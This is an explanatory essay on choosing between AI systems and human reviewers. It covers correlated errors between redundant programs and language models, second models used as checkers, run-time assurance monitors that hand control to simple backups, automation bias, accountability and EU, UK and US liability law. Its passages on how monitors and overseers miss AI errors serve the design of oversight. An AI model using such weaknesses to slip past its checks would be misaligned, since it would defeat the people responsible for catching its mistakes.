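Nobody has tested this policy on real work. Its most doubtful assumption is that the supervisor learns of every error at once. In the heart-sound experiment, most physicians failed to notice that the AI had become useless, and a supervisor like that would take over far too late. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delays let errors accumulate and may make continuous supervision more valuable. Their model also leaves out emergencies, in which a person must be able to stop the AI immediately. An organisation should set a separate rule for emergencies and use the model mainly as a reason to check more closely after any confirmed error.

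It also has to make sure that the people who take over can handle the work. If the invented agency's panel normally decides only the hard fifth of cases, it sees about 38 a week. If the AI stops, the panel gets all 192. If it can decide at most 60 a week, it would be 264 cases behind after a two-week outage. Once the AI was running again, the panel would have room for only 22 extra cases a week, so it would need another 12 weeks to catch up.

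## Backup systems and failures they share

The AI's answers can sway the panel that reviews them. The hypothetical agency could avoid this by having the AI and the panel judge every case separately, and acting only when they agree. Engineers have long built reliable systems from less reliable parts in this way. If the parts disagree, the system switches to a *safe state*, one it can enter without causing serious harm. For the agency, that could mean leaving the case open until someone else has looked at it.

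If all decisions are yes-or-no, a wrong one now takes effect only when both judges are wrong. Multiplying their error rates gives 2% × 1% = 0.02%, or two wrong decisions a year. But this is correct only if the errors are independent, so that the panel is no more likely to be wrong about a case when the AI is wrong about it. The agency's two judges find the same cases hard:

| | Share of cases | AI's error rate | Panel's error rate | Both wrong, as a share of all cases |
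|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.001% |
| Hard | 20% | 8% | 4% | 0.064% |
| All | 100% | 2% | 1% | 0.065% |

The true figure is more than three times the prediction, and nearly all of it comes from the hard cases. The 0.065% figure is still based on the assumption that errors are independent within each group. The true rate will be higher if some hard cases are much harder than others for both judges.

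Six or seven wrong decisions a year would still be far fewer than the panel's 100, but the agency would also have to resolve the disagreements, which make up 2% + 1% − 2 × 0.065% = 2.87% of cases, or 287 a year. Siding with the panel every time would bring the error rate back to 1%. Asking a second panel instead would add only about €9 to the average cost of a case, because so few cases would need it. Running both judges on everything costs €305 a case. Including the cost of wrong decisions, the whole arrangement would be cheaper than passing on only the hard cases, which costs €665 a case, provided that the second panel got fewer than about 22% of the disagreements wrong. The first panel would also need time for all 10,000 cases.

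### Why separate work does not mean separate errors

The theory comes from software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program without contact, and the computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how often such versions fail together. For each input, let *θ* be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability *θ*². Averaged over all inputs,

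chance that both fail = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The first term is the product of the failure rates. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so programmers who work separately will still tend to fail together on the difficult inputs. The same applies when people do the task. Two specialist panels with the error rates in the table would both be wrong in 0.0325% of cases, instead of the 0.01% given by the first term alone.

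The effect grows when a system needs extreme reliability. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 1 input in 5,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail less than once in a billion inputs, but reaching that rate in the example takes 17 programs. Adding programs can even make a vote less reliable, because if 60% of programs fail on some input, a larger vote is more likely to get that input wrong.

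One way to reduce shared failures is to deliberately make the versions different. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to teams that use different methods, and showed that their programs could in principle fail together *less* often than independent ones if the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Suppose the agency's panel got only 0.25% of the AI's hard cases wrong, and about 1.2% of the rest. Its average would still be 1%, but the panel and the AI would both be wrong in only about 0.009% of cases. A person and an AI may therefore make a better pair than two people or two AIs, if they find different cases hard.

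### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

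The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities often made the same mistakes. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

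Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, objected that the students had followed no rigorous development process and had tested their programs too little. He and his former students said that their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, had found hardly any identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the Los Angeles experiments that published failure rates. They added that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail independently. A NASA study of 20 programs, developed with a method close to the one Avizienis recommended, later confirmed Knight and Leveson's result.

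The reply is convincing on independence, since the critics had published no statistical test of it. Voting still helped a great deal in the experiment, and Knight and Leveson never said it was useless. A single program failed in 0.07% of cases on average, and a vote among three failed in 0.004%. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed in about 0.0001% of cases, so an engineer who multiplied the individual failure rates would have expected a system nearly 40 times as reliable as the real one.

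Forty years later, AI systems make similar shared mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents from several companies, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 test cases. Two or more of these programs failed on the same case 429 times in a million, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Using different agents did not reliably help. More than half of the pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same cases. Many programs used the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

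A vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. It mainly protected against a very bad program, since the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio failed 419 times.

### One language model checking another

A second AI costs €5 a case, compared with €300 for the panel, but its value as a backup depends on how many errors the two AIs share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. This agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. As AI systems improve, a second one may therefore be less likely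 to expose the errors that remain.

Such agreement makes a majority vote misleading. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

Measuring how often pairs of models fail together is not enough to predict how often a whole group will. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17 (5.2%). The correlations between pairs had predicted 2.3%. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have been right on more than 94.8% of the problems. Because only 17 problems were involved, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A mistake in the answer key would also look like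 an error that all the models share.

People may share fewer errors than language models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But the human figures come from other research, and some outcomes surprise everybody, so the real gap may be smaller.

The second AI can also check the first one's work instead of answering the question itself. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Opus and one by a different model found 56.7%, which still left more than two-fifths undetected. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest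 of the other models, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

None of these studies gives the agency the figure it needs, which is the share of its AI's errors that a second AI would also make on the agency's own cases. Suppose each AI gets 2% of cases wrong, and the panel settles their disagreements and gets 4% of those wrong:

| Share of errors the two AIs have in common | Final error rate | Expected cost per case |
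|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 0.20% | €120 |
| 50% | 1.08% | €556 |
| 80% | 1.63% | €828 |
| 100% | 2% | €1,010 |

A second AI can be worthwhile even if it misses half of the first one's errors, because it is cheap and leaves the panel only 200 cases a year. Passing on the hard cases costs €665, and two AIs cost less than that if they share fewer than about 62% of their errors. A test on 1,000 cases probably wouldn't show whether they do. If the second AI made 10 of the first one's 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the shared proportion would run from 27% to 73%, which includes 62%.

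The agency should therefore count joint errors on as many cases as it can, and count them again whenever either model changes. It can't assume that models from different suppliers fail independently, because companies train their models on overlapping public data, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues. The paper also describes errors that no mixture of models can catch. If the agency's instructions misstate the law, every AI that follows them will make the same mistake, and so will the panel if it uses the same instructions.

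### A simple backup for a complex system

A backup can have a narrower job than the system it protects. In the *Simplex architecture*, a complex controller normally runs a machine, and a much simpler one takes over if the machine is about to become unsafe. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to 1998 work by Seto and colleagues, and the phrase "simplicity to control complexity" to Sha in 2001. The simple controller may be slow and inefficient. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that it only has to keep the machine safe, or make it safe again, and be simple enough for engineers to verify.

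In aviation this approach is called *run-time assurance*, because it keeps a system safe while it runs instead of relying only on proof during design. The standards organisation ASTM International wrote the main guide, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), with drones in mind. A monitor checks the aircraft, the complex controller or both. When it detects trouble, a switch hands control to the simple backup, called a "recovery function". Another component checks the incoming data, so that the monitor doesn't rely on readings from a faulty sensor.

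The hardest part is deciding when to switch to the backup. Suppose an AI is flying a drone at 20 metres per second towards a boundary it must not cross, and the backup can only brake.

1. The designers define the safe state, which here means staying on the right side of the boundary.
2. They calculate from where the backup can still keep the drone there. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres.
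3. They allow for delay. Suppose up to half a second can pass between a measurement and the start of braking, and the AI might accelerate at 5 metres per second squared all that time. The drone would travel 10.6 metres, reach 22.5 metres per second and then need 50.6 metres to stop.
4. They add a margin, say 5 metres, for errors in measuring position and speed.

The monitor should then switch as soon as

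distance to boundary ≤ *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² ÷ 2*b* + margin

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay, *a* the AI's greatest possible acceleration and *b* the braking. At 20 metres per second the drone has to switch about 66 metres from the boundary, and at 10 metres per second about 26 metres from it. The monitor repeats the calculation with every new measurement. Once the drone is safe again, the monitor can return control to the AI, but only with some room to spare, because otherwise control might flip back and forth many times a second.

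A larger margin makes a crossing less likely but interrupts more flights that would have been fine. ASTM therefore wants designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms. It also restricts the aircraft to conditions in which both the monitor and a recovery function work, so a drone must not fly in wind that would keep its backup from braking hard enough.

This arrangement largely removes the need to show that the AI almost never fails. The monitor responds to the drone's position and speed, so the reason the AI flew too close doesn't matter. If the AI is less reliable, the backup takes over more often, which is a nuisance but not necessarily dangerous. The monitor, the switch and the backup must be shown to be reliable instead, and Nagarajan and colleagues write that they must meet the same level of assurance that the complex controller, here the AI, would otherwise have needed.

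An AI and its backup can fail from the same cause. If the AI wrongly approached the boundary once in 1,000 hours, and the backup failed once in a million takeovers, the drone would cross the boundary once in a billion hours. But this calculation must use the backup's failure rate in the conditions that make the AI fail. A storm that causes the AI to err may also weaken the brakes, and a faulty position sensor could give both the AI and the monitor the wrong position.

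The complex controller can also be a person. ASTM's first example is the system that automatically keeps American F-16 fighters from crashing into the ground. The pilot flies until a crash is imminent, then an autopilot pulls the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot. A pilot's licence is some evidence of reliability, but a disoriented or unconscious pilot cannot use the skills it certifies.

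### When there is nowhere safe to go

Both voting and run-time assurance work much better when the system has a safe state to fall back on. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system near Gothenburg in which two programs controlled the signals, and any difference between their results turned the lights red. They also mention the Airbus A310, whose flap controls disconnected if two programs disagreed by too much for too long. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but the crew had backup procedures for landing without those controls. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that a critical system had no safe state, so they counted detected failures as no better than undetected ones.

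When a diagnosis is urgent, a disagreement between an AI and its backup may leave no safe option. Suppose an AI and a doctor disagree about whether a clot or a bleed caused a patient's stroke. A drug that dissolves clots may save the patient if the cause is a clot but kill them if it is a bleed, and waiting does harm either way. The disagreement is still useful if there is time for another scan or a second doctor. If there isn't, somebody has to choose between two risky actions, and the backup has only shown that the choice is uncertain.

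Run-time assurance is also harder to apply to medical diagnosis than to drones. A drone's monitor can measure the distance to a boundary without being able to fly well, but a monitor that could reliably detect a wrong diagnosis would have to be about as good at diagnosis as the AI. The system would have no safe fallback either, because no simple treatment is safe for every patient.

When one kind of error is much worse than the other, the default can be chosen to avoid the worse one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients need a follow-up test, and two judges each miss 10 of them and raise 45 false alarms. If either judge's warning is enough to order the test, and their errors are independent, only about one patient who needs the test goes without it, but about 88 patients are tested unnecessarily. If the judges share half of their misses, five patients who need the test go without it. Acting on either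 warning suits a cheap and harmless test, but not a dangerous operation.

Simple backups can also enforce limits that are easy to check. In a system like Utah's, a short program could block any renewal for a medicine outside the approved list or above a maximum dose, even if the AI had approved it. The program could not tell whether an approved medicine at a normal dose was still right for the patient. Blocking a renewal is safe only if someone can handle the request before the patient runs out of tablets.

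## Who answers for the choice and its failures

Some decisions will be wrong under any arrangement, and people will ask who is responsible. They may mean who chose the system, who could have prevented the failure, or who pays for the harm, and these are often different people. Suppose the invented agency buys its AI from a supplier, and the AI wrongly refuses an application. The agency's director chose the AI. The supplier might have prevented the error by testing more cases of that kind, or a reviewer might have prevented it by reading the file. The agency, the supplier or an insurer may pay compensation, and if none does, the applicant bears the €50,000 loss.

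The director should answer for the quality of the choice, given what the agency could have known at the time. A wrong decision does not show that the director chose badly, since the panel would also make about 100 wrong decisions a year.

### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, blame often goes to whoever was closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little real control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

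One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and drained cooling water from the reactor. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, and the indirect one misled them into thinking there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe behind the accident but had kept the reactor running. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators erred but argues that the focus on their mistakes hid the decisions of designers, managers and regulators.

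She also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its safety driver was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but police said she had been streaming a television programme. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case is less clear than Three Mile Island, because the driver could have looked at the road. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a machine that seldom required intervention, and people are known to do that job badly.

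The invented agency could create a moral crumple zone without meaning to. Suppose it hires one person to approve all 10,000 of the AI's decisions. Working 1,600 hours a year, this person has less than ten minutes for each decision. If they catch 30% of the AI's 200 errors, they will have approved the other 140.

Spatola (2026) warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that public bodies may assume a person is exercising judgment merely because that person is present. He reports that people in his own research relied increasingly on systems that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. He wants agencies to test whether staff can still spot failures after long use, and to ensure they can override the AI in practice as well as on paper. Companies face the same problem. The Straits Times mentions that Amazon reportedly requires senior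 engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues. Blaming those engineers for a bad change is fair only if they had the time and information to notice the problem and the authority to stop it.

### Does somebody have to be to blame?

Some philosophers think that certain decisions need an accountable person, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that neither the maker nor the user of a machine that learns can predict what it will do. He concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody can fairly be blamed.

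Robert Sparrow applied this idea in 2007 to weapons that choose their own targets. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers for what the weapon had learned to do, or the commander for a choice they could not control, and that punishing the machine would make no sense. He held that a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death, so armies should not use such weapons. This argument does not depend on how many mistakes the weapon makes.

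*Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025) lists other common reasons for giving people the final say. Many believe that only people can weigh moral consequences and that decisions about life and death are too important to delegate. People also find human control reassuring. Söffker and Shyshova nevertheless ask whether it is right to put a less reliable person in charge of a more reliable machine. They describe an experiment on recognising objects in road traffic under time pressure, in which the AI working alone did best. People working alone made errors in about 15% of cases when they had six or eight seconds, and in 20% when they had five.

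The opposing view is that choosing a less reliable decision-maker harms the people it decides about, and that whoever deploys a machine can take responsibility for it. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defended a version of this view in 2016, in reply to Sparrow. They compared autonomous weapons with other engineered products, for which a public authority decides how often they may fail. The manufacturer must meet that standard, and users must use the product properly. If they all do and someone still dies, no individual may be to blame, but it is clear who accepted the risk.

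A known failure rate makes the responsibility gap much smaller. The agency cannot predict which cases its AI will get wrong, but it knows to expect about 200 errors a year. If it uses the AI anyway, it is responsible for those errors much as a city that raises a speed limit is responsible for the additional deaths it expected. Matthias's argument is stronger for kinds of failure that no test covered, and for an AI that keeps learning after the agency approves it.

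With the original figures, both sides prefer the panel to the AI alone. The panel prevents 100 errors a year, and its members can explain their decisions. The two sides disagree only if the figures are reversed, so that the AI gets 1% of cases wrong and the panel 2%. Suppose that a wrong decision still does €50,000 of harm, and that the victim suffers an additional harm, *A*, if no individual made the decision. Leaving running costs aside, the panel is the better choice only if

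2% × €50,000 < 1% × (€50,000 + *A*)

which means that *A* must be more than €50,000. Having no individual to hold accountable would have to be worse for the victim than the wrong decision itself. If the running costs of €300 and €5 are included, *A* must be more than €79,500.

That seems far too high for most administrative decisions. But if the panel got only 1.1% wrong, *A* would only need to be €5,000 before running costs, so accountability could reasonably settle a close choice.

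The agency could also provide some accountability much more cheaply by letting the AI decide and giving anyone who objects a hearing before the panel. If a tenth of applicants asked for one, the hearings would cost €300,000 a year. Using the panel for everything would cost €7.95 million a year more than using the AI, including the harm from 100 additional errors. Because the panel is now less accurate than the AI, the agency would have to check that hearings corrected more errors than they introduced.

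Someone who agrees with Sparrow can reply that this calculation is irrelevant because people have a right to a human decision in matters like killing or criminal punishment. That position is coherent, but acting on it means other people suffer additional errors. For an agency that decides ordinary applications, it seems enough that the organisation is responsible and people have a real right of appeal.

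### What European law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not generally require a person to make or check every decision. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text of the rule, requires that these people be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), override the output and stop the system in a safe state. For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

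The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If deployers have reason to believe that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep its logs for at least six months.

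These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including hiring and access to public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

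Even then, Article 14 will set no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An agency might satisfy the rule on automation bias with a training course, but reviewers in experiments have missed many errors even when they had reason to be careful.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, including software. It applies to products that enter the market or first come into use after 8 December 2026. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

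A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so an AI that gets 2% of cases wrong would not be defective just because a rival gets 1% wrong. Since software defects can be very hard to prove, a court must sometimes presume that a product is defective, for example if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence it had to disclose. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

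The directive also makes it harder for manufacturers to use a reviewer as a moral crumple zone. If a defective AI and the doctor reviewing its output both miss a tumour, the doctor's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor under national law, but it cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient.

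However, the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property not used solely for professional purposes, and loss of private data. An applicant who lost €50,000 because the hypothetical agency wrongly refused a payment would normally have to claim under other national laws.

### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Britain has tried to settle who is responsible for self-driving vehicles before they go on sale. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires each authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity" with general responsibility for keeping it safe and legal. This entity must be of good repute and financially sound. The "user-in-charge", a person who may have to take over, is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the vehicle drives itself.

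When the vehicle asks that person to take control, it must give them enough time to do so, and it must deal safely with the situation if they don't. This makes it much less likely that someone who had two seconds to react will take the blame for a crash. Under a separate 2018 law, the vehicle's insurer compensates the victims first and can then reclaim the money from whoever was at fault, so victims don't have to wait while others dispute who that was.

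The act requires safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on a draft of those principles, proposes to require only equal safety, which is still stricter than matching the average driver. Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought this standard too low for machines. The department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that adopting one would depart from planned international rules and delay the safety benefits.

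The department wants to assess behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, instead of relying on a failure rate. It assumes vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers overall. Behaviour can be tested before a vehicle has driven millions of miles, but a vehicle could pass the tests and still fail in rare situations. The minister therefore also has to assess the fleet's actual performance every year.

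The minister cannot authorise any vehicle under the act until the principles take effect. They were still in draft in June 2026, and Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government expects to complete the full framework by late 2027.

### Benavides v. Tesla

An American jury has divided blame for a fatal crash between the driver and the carmaker, Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. Electrek reports that the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected the stop sign and the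 parked car.

McGee could have prevented the crash by watching the road. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, partly because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The victims' side argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated what it could do.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The verdict against Tesla totaled about $243 million.

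The trial judge upheld the result in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The case was still pending in July, when several business groups filed arguments supporting Tesla. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment and points out that the jury mainly blamed the driver. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) objects that the verdict would create a duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry.

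A company can contribute less to a crash than the driver and still have acted recklessly, so the driver's larger share of the blame does not by itself make the punitive damages wrong. The court must decide whether Tesla acted recklessly.

Under the EU directive's rule, McGee's fault would not have reduced what Tesla owed the people he hit, because he was a third party. Tesla could have been liable for the whole $129 million, though it might have been able to recover McGee's share from him. The rule protects victims when a driver cannot pay, but the manufacturer may then have to pay for the driver's carelessness.

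### How liability changes the choice

An organisation may choose a different option if it does not pay for the harm its errors cause. If the invented agency paid no compensation, it would compare only the running costs, €5 with €300, and choose the AI. If it compensated every victim in full, it would compare €1,005 with €800 and choose the panel. The agency is indifferent when it bears a share *s* of the harm such that

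€5 + *s* × €1,000 = €300 + *s* × €500

which gives *s* = 59%. If many victims never learn that the decision was wrong, or cannot prove it, the agency could easily pay less than that and choose the option that is worse for society.

Liability can also affect what individual professionals do with an AI's advice. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). They asked members of the public to imagine themselves as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient:

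| What the AI had done | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |
| The same, and the jurors learned how often the AI's alarms were false | 49% | 73% |

Overruling an AI that turned out to be right made the radiologist look much more blameworthy, while having an AI agree with the radiologist gave no clear protection. A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to follow alarms that are probably false, since a needless scan is much less likely to end in court than a missed cancer. Telling jurors about false alarms reduced this effect, at least for the brain bleed, which is another reason to measure and publish error rates. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case, so the effect in court may differ.

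Refusing to use an AI could also create legal liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The court did not accept the excuse that few other owners provided them. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion, later proposed a formula under which a person is negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

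For the invented agency, the panel costs €295 more per case than the AI and prevents €500 of expected harm. Letting the AI decide alone would therefore be negligent under Hand's formula. If the AI's error rate fell to 1.5%, the panel would prevent only €250 of harm, and the agency could let the AI decide alone. If the AI were both cheaper and more accurate than the panel, not using it would be hard to defend. Courts do not apply the formula so mechanically, though. In medicine they usually ask what a competent colleague would have done, so a doctor is unlikely to be negligent for ignoring an AI until its use is common.

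In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau feared that hospitals would rely on AI mainly to avoid lawsuits, even where a doctor and an AI would do better together. Doctors could then lose the skills needed to check the AI, and there would be fewer human diagnoses to train the next one. They suggested changing the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved. That makes sense where doctors improve the result, but where they make it worse, the rule would harm current patients to preserve doctors' skills.

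### Utah's staged approach

Utah's prescription pilot gives the AI more independence as evidence accumulates. If physicians found no errors in the 250 requests they check in advance for each group of medicines, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If another 1,000 checks, made after the renewals have gone out, also found no errors, that limit would fall to about 0.24%. These later checks add most of the evidence but come too late to stop a wrong renewal. For medicines that can do serious harm, checking more requests in advance would be safer.

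Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance that covers its AI, much as a doctor's policy covers a doctor. An injured patient can then seek compensation without having to blame a physician who never saw the request. Insurance could also encourage the choice of more reliable systems, because an insurer that knew the failure rates would charge more for less reliable ones. But the pilot has completed too few renewals to give an insurer much evidence to set a fair price, and having insurance does not show that the AI is safe.

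The pilot also shows why it should be clear from the start who can stop a system. It continued for months after the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for its suspension.

### What a decision record should state

An organisation can settle many of these questions before anything goes wrong by writing down what it chose and why, but many do not. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that have opinions about whether their AI is high-risk but no approved written decision, and that treat an organisational chart as proof of human oversight.

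The invented agency's record might look like this if it lets the AI decide easy cases and passes the hard ones to the panel:

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task and failure | 10,000 applications a year; a failure is a decision that specialists judge to be wrong when they recheck it |
| AI alone | 2% wrong (95% interval 1.2% to 3.1%); €1,005 a case |
| Panel alone | 1% wrong (0.5% to 1.8%); €800 a case |
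| AI, with hard cases passed to the panel | 1.2% wrong (0.9% to 1.5%); €665 a case |
| Waiting | €1,500 a case, from the delay |
| Choice and reason | Pass hard cases to the panel; this saves €1.35 million a year compared with the panel alone, but probably causes 20 more wrong decisions |
| Who made the choice | The director, by name, with any objections from the panel |
| Who pays for errors | The agency, which sets aside €6 million a year for about 120 wrong decisions |
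| Who may stop the AI | The manager on duty or the head of the panel, immediately and without asking anyone |
| What happens then | The panel takes the most urgent cases, up to 60 a week |
| What triggers a new decision | A new version of the AI, new instructions or a change in the law; six errors in a monthly check of 100 decisions; more than 25% of cases passed on; otherwise, one year |

The record should also identify the test that produced each rate. For example, the third option's interval would come from a test of the whole route that found 60 errors in 5,000 cases.

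The most uncomfortable entry covers the 20 more wrong decisions. The intervals overlap, so the true difference could be smaller or larger, or could favour the AI. The director also has to explain why the agency has no fixed rule that the AI must do no worse than the panel. If the director will not sign that entry, the agency should use the panel for every case.

A suspected failure should be enough grounds to stop the AI. Britain's act lets the minister suspend a vehicle's authorisation on suspicion while investigating, and the agency could give its manager the same power over the AI. A mistaken stop would delay about 130 cases a week, so the manager should also know who can restart the AI and what evidence that person needs.

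The agency should decide again when one of the alternatives changes, even if the AI has not. If the panel's price fell from €300 to €100 a case, using it for every case would cost €600 a case, compared with €625 for sending it only the hard cases, and would produce fewer errors.
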